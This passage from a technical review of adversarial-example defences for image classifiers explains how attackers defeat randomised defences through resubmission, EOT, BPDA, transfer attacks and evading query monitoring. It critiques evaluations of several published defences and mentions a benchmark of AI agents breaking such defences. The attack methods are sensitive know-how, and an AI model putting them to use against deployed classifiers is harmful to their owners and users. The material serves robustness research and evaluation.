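When the vote is random, an attacker can search for an image that brings it close to a tie, then resubmit that image until it is misclassified. Lucas and colleagues observed this weakness in randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split them into groups and took a vote within each. Once the attacker could retry, accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

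Voting also gives the attacker more accurate information, as Qin and colleagues point out. Averaging the scores of 256 copies, the number the augmented random forest (ARF) uses, reduces random errors by a factor of 16, so the attacker learns as much from one query as from 256 queries to a system that uses a single copy. ARF's forest combines the copies differently, but its answers should also vary much less than those for a single copy. The only published query attack on the full system, A-Square, was probably too short to test this.

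The owner can rule out retries by fixing the random draws. Lucas and colleagues fixed them in three defences, which they then attacked with white-box PGD. Randomised smoothing was just as robust with fixed noise once it used about five copies. DiffPure's robustness fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but only to 83% when it alternated between two. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the diffusion model, which removes the noise. The drop to 67% could also mean that the randomness had made the original attack too weak.

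Fixed random draws also give a query attacker exact scores to guide the search. Computing the draws from the image's pixel values would prevent the attacker from averaging out the randomness by sending the same image repeatedly. But changing one pixel by one brightness step would produce a new draw, so the attacker could average over nearly identical images instead.

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on a similar network and needs only one query to submit it. Noise in the scores doesn't affect this attack, because the attacker never uses them. Random scaling and Gradient Confusion therefore give no protection against it, since they leave the label unchanged.

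Random crops, rotations and ARF's copies can still disrupt a transferred perturbation. But the attacker can transform the image at random while attacking the substitute network, as A-PGD does with ARF's own network. A-PGD's images transferred well to other networks on CIFAR-10. Ali and colleagues say that protecting random defences against transfer attacks is an open problem. Training a substitute takes computing power and data, but many kinds of trained network are free to download.

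### Rate limits, monitoring and the attacker's costs

Under a rate limit, attacks that need more queries take longer. With 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who needs 115 per image can fool the classifier on eight images a day. If noise and averaging raise the number needed to 10,000, each image takes ten days. Using several accounts shortens the wait in proportion. ARF is slow enough to limit the rate even without a set limit. It takes about 3.6 seconds per Tiny ImageNet image, so 10,000 queries take ten hours.

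Monitoring compares each query with earlier ones, because a search sends many nearly identical images and ordinary users rarely do. It works well alongside noise, since exact repeats are the easiest queries to spot. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the owner to store and search a long history. Ali and colleagues describe attacks that have evaded monitoring with queries different enough from each other to avoid a match. Neither a rate limit nor monitoring does much against a transfer attack that sends one image.

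The extra queries matter most to attackers who have no similar network, pay for each query or risk losing their account, and need to fool the system on many images. If an attack that took 115 queries now takes 10,000, it may no longer be worth the money. The extra queries matter much less to someone who needs only one image and can wait, and not at all to someone who has the weights. An owner who expects the first kind of attacker can get this benefit without ARF's 256 copies by adding noise to the pixels, which takes a single pass through the network per query.

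## How can one tell whether a claimed gain is real?

A claimed gain is more likely to be real if it survives an attack designed for the defence and the results pass a few consistency checks. Most of these checks compare two attacks. If the stronger attack seems to do less damage than the weaker one, it is not working properly, and the reported robust accuracy is too high. Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of such checks in 2019 from mistakes they had seen in published evaluations. They warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all, so passing them removes only some reasons for doubt.

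### More steps and larger budgets

An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack. If it doesn't, its steps may be too large or its gradients may be misleading. The augmented random forest (ARF) on a TRADES network failed this check on three of four datasets, where one-step FGSM did more damage than the ten-step BPDA attack.

The evaluator should also double the number of attack steps. If accuracy drops, the first run was too short. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with ε = 8/255 generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, but some cases have taken a million.

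Accuracy should never rise as the perturbation budget grows, because the attacker can still make every change that the smaller budget allowed. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so the classifier can't do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, so accuracy should fall to zero. An attack that leaves accuracy above these levels has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist.

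### White-box and black-box attacks

An attacker who has the network's weights can ignore them and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack should succeed at least as often as any black-box one. If it doesn't, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Ding and colleagues' forest hybrid failed this check, since an attack through a substitute network often succeeded while the white-box C&W attack never did.

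Carlini and colleagues suggest three black-box tests: a gradient-free attack, a transfer attack from the undefended network, and at least 10,000 random perturbations of each image. But they point out that randomised defences also confuse gradient-free attacks. Against a defence based on random transformations, the gradient-free attack Square may therefore fail for the same reason as the gradient-based attack PGD, and comparing their results won't reveal the problem.

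### Enough random draws

If the defence is random, the evaluator should average the gradient over more and more draws until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of draws tested, the last measured accuracy is too high.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing a defence's random settings and attacking that fixed version. This attack should succeed. If it fails, something other than the randomness is blocking it, and more random draws won't help. The learned stand-ins for BaRT's transformations were such an obstacle because their gradients were poor.

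### Counting every attack, image by image

An attacker can try several attacks on an image and keep whichever works. Let $c$ be 1 if the classifier gets an attacked image right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For a set of images $X$ and a set of attacks $A$, the fair measure is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\min_{a \in A}\; c\big(a(x)\big)$$

Here is an invented example with five images, all classified correctly before the attacks.

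| | PGD | Square | Transfer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| Image 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Image 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Image 4 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Image 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The lowest accuracy under any single attack is 60%, but only one image in five survives all three attacks. PGD does as well as Square on average, so it seems to pass the white-box check, but it missed images 3 and 4, which the black-box attacks broke. A better white-box attack might break image 5 too.

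A random defence can misclassify an image by chance, so every extra attack is another chance for an error, even if the attack itself had no effect. Once an attack has finished, the evaluator should therefore classify the resulting image many times with new random draws.

### Why an adaptive test can still be too weak

Almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random. The designers of all but one defence agreed that the attack worked.

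A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend finding the defence's one or two most important components and attacking them as simply as possible. A higher value of the attack's loss also has to mean a stronger attack. This may not hold for the average cross-entropy over random copies of an image, because the copies that the network already misclassifies can dominate the average.

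They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The same was later true of Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations. A defence's designers should therefore compare the robustness of the combination to that of adversarial training alone, using the strongest attack against each.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported very high robustness without adversarial training. Their system makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them to the same size. It adds noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour. The network receives the four copies as a single image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

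The system also takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones mostly unaffected. It combines the layers' logits with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining value from all of that class's values.
3. Give each class its third-highest value, and choose the class with the highest result.

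The table applies this to the logits from the earlier four-copy example, treating each copy as a layer. Each cell shows the original logit, then its values after the first and second steps.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 8 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −7 → −7 | 0 → −8 → −7 |
| Layer 2 | 1 → −2 → −2 | 3 → 0 → 0 | 0 → −3 → −2 |
| Layer 3 | 0 → −2 → −2 | 2 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −1 → 0 |
| Layer 4 | 2 → −1 → −1 | 3 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −2 → −1 |
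| Third-highest value | −2 | 0 | −2 |

CrossMax gives "dog", as the forest did, while the summed logits gave "cat". But each class's score depends on only a few layers at a time, and the set of layers changes during an attack, so the gradient is a poor guide for the attacker.

Under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, with ε = 8/255, an ensemble of three such models had 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these to 78.1% and 51.3%. The best networks on RobustBench at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 71.9% has a margin of error of about eight points.

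Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely. When they let an attack change an image without limit, the result looked like the target class to a person, as is typical of robust networks. This suggests that the defence would pass the unlimited-budget check, but an attack that makes progress over large distances can still get stuck when changes are limited to 8/255.

Their own results give reason for doubt. For a smaller network, they report 64.1% accuracy under attack, but the same table gives 44.5% after the second of the two attacks. The higher figure probably comes from classifying the attacked images again with new random draws. If so, the attack stopped too early, as AutoAttack did against Sitawarin and colleagues' defence.

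Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) independently evaluated this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. (This is Jie Zhang, not the Zhang of the leaf attack on forests.) They first tested the original attack on a network modified so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to test the defence.

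They then trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. The first four PGD rows below are cumulative.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the logits instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD with EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
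| PGD with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD, an existing attack, lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did when run for enough steps. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from another existing method, which was to remove CrossMax while computing the attack and then use the resulting images against the real defence.

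Zhang and colleagues attacked a single model, because the larger models that produced the 71.9% and 78.1% figures were not public. They therefore could not independently check those two figures, though the larger models use the same components.

In the first version of this evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured its 8/255 budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Two stages could therefore change a pixel by 16/255 and three by 24/255. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported changes as large as 160/255, 20 times the allowed amount, and said that the defence kept some robustness when the attack stayed within the budget.

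Given the corrected results in the table above, some robustness may remain, but far less than Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and use a separate program to check the defence's accuracy on them. Readers should expect this check in any attack paper, because an attack that breaks the rules makes a defence look worse than it is.

### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put four small trained filters in front of an unchanged classifier. The system applies one of them, chosen at random, to each image. Each filter makes a slight change to the image, and training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions. For two filters with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the measure of agreement is

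$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}\right)^2$$

Gradient agreement is 1 if the gradients are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Low agreement should stop a perturbation made for one filter from working on the others, and Guesmi and Shafique give a theorem to that effect.

But an attacker can use all four filters at once, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the four gradients are perfectly separated, with each at right angles to the others, and have the same length. A small L2 step along their sum still raises the loss for every filter, at half the rate of an equal step along that filter's own gradient.

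The main adaptive tests used ImageNet, 40 steps, five random draws per step and ε = 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

| | No attack | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT | PGD with BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 53.8% | 50.1% | 60.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 57.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 56.7% | 54.9% | 64.2% |

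Guesmi and Shafique emphasise the results with BPDA, which are the highest of the three. But DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA. Replacing the filters with the identity function only makes the gradient less accurate, so the results with EOT alone are the ones to use.

Even those are too high, as an experiment in the appendix shows. It varies the number of draws for ViT-B/16.

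| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4/255, accuracy falls by 19 points as the number of draws rises from five to 20, and it is still falling at 20. The 82.0% in the first row is also slightly higher than the accuracy without an attack.

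Five random draws are too few to cover all four filters reliably, since they miss at least one 77% of the time. Ten draws miss at least one 22% of the time, and 20 draws 1%. An attacker could instead run the image through each filter once, which gives the exact average gradient for the same computation as four draws. Guesmi and Shafique don't report this attack. Even it would not be conclusive, because Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that following the average gradient can miss perturbations that fool only some of the networks in a random selection.

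Guesmi and Shafique ran many other tests. Accuracy fell as the allowed perturbation grew, as it should, but they tested the adaptive attack only up to 8/255 and report no runs with more than 40 steps. They also checked that the computed gradient matched the change in loss after a tiny step with the same random filters. This shows that the gradient is correct for those filters, but not that five draws are enough.

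They also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth surface, but they moved the image in two random directions, and such moves hardly affect a network's output. In their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues made a similar plot with one direction pointing towards an adversarial example, and found large spikes.

The best evidence for DRIFT is that ResNet-v2's accuracy under PGD with five-draw EOT fell from 53.8% to 3.7% without the training terms that separate the gradients. Separating the gradients clearly makes this attack much less effective, but the result doesn't show whether the separation removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find.

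The test set also seems to have had only 189 images, since all nine results for one of the JPEG baselines on ResNet-v2 are whole multiples of 1/189. That would give most of these figures a margin of error of about seven percentage points. All of these figures come from Guesmi and Shafique, not from an independent team.

### MOAT

*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends against attacks that slow a network down rather than change its labels. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Some versions save computation by dropping the tokens that matter least. An attack called DeSparsify alters the image so that all the tokens seem equally important and the network keeps more of them.

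MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and applies JPEG compression. The table gives the results on 500 ImageNet images, with computation in billions of operations per image.

| | DeiT-Small, computation | DeiT-Small, accuracy | DeiT-Tiny, computation | DeiT-Tiny, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping all tokens | 4.54 | 83.3% | 1.23 | 78.8% |
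| Dropping tokens | 3.12 | 83.5% | 0.83 | 79.0% |
| Dropping tokens, under attack | 3.98 | 65.1% | 1.05 | 55.4% |
| The same with MOAT | 3.26 | 73.7% | 0.87 | 64.8% |
| MOAT, no attack | 3.16 | 76.5% | 0.83 | 67.4% |

On DeiT-Small, the attack undoes 61% of the savings from dropping tokens, and MOAT reduces this to about 10%. But MOAT also lowers accuracy on clean images by 7 points on DeiT-Small and almost 12 on DeiT-Tiny.

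The attacker in these tests knows the network but not MOAT. Goyal and colleagues only argue that an adaptive attack would be difficult, because the random resizing makes gradients unstable and the rounding in JPEG compression blocks them. They acknowledge that an attacker would need EOT, and say this would require much more computation.

EOT and BPDA were designed to overcome those two obstacles. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests, all four networks had 0% accuracy under BPDA with EOT when JPEG compression was the only defence. Those attacks changed the predicted labels, but an attack on efficiency can use the same methods with a different loss.

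The median filter isn't much of an obstacle either. Its output is always one of the nine pixel values in the neighbourhood, so the gradient passes to that pixel.

The same checks apply to MOAT if the evaluator measures computation instead of accuracy. More attack steps or a larger perturbation budget should never reduce computation, and an attacker with no limit on the perturbation should be able to raise it close to the amount needed to keep all tokens. Goyal and colleagues report only one budget, 8/255. The only evidence for MOAT is a non-adaptive test by its own designers.

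### What a proper test costs

The number of gradients per image roughly indicates how much computation a test needs. DRIFT's main test used 40 steps with five draws each, or 200 gradients. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps and 100 draws, or 40,000 gradients. That is feasible for a few hundred images on a fast network, but a slow defence may take too long to test. Guesmi and Shafique measured up to 17 seconds per image for DiffPure, the defence based on a diffusion model. At that speed, 40,000 forward passes would take almost eight days for one image, not counting the backward passes.

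Checking a defence also takes people's time. Carlini and colleagues report that, in the 2018 study of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. Designers can save others most of this work by releasing their code and trained weights. In 2019 there was only about one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing a defence.

AI agents might make it easier to re-evaluate defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether language models can break published image defences without human help. The agent has to write a working attack and is scored on each defence by the attack's success rate. The paper describes the task as hard but not out of reach for the models of early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the paper may understate what current ones can do.

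Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. But they broke their targets using only known techniques, as did Zhang and colleagues, and an agent might learn to choose and combine such techniques. A separate program could easily confirm an agent's successful attack by checking the budget and classifying the images again. If the attack failed, that would be little evidence that the defence works unless the same agent had broken similar defences before.
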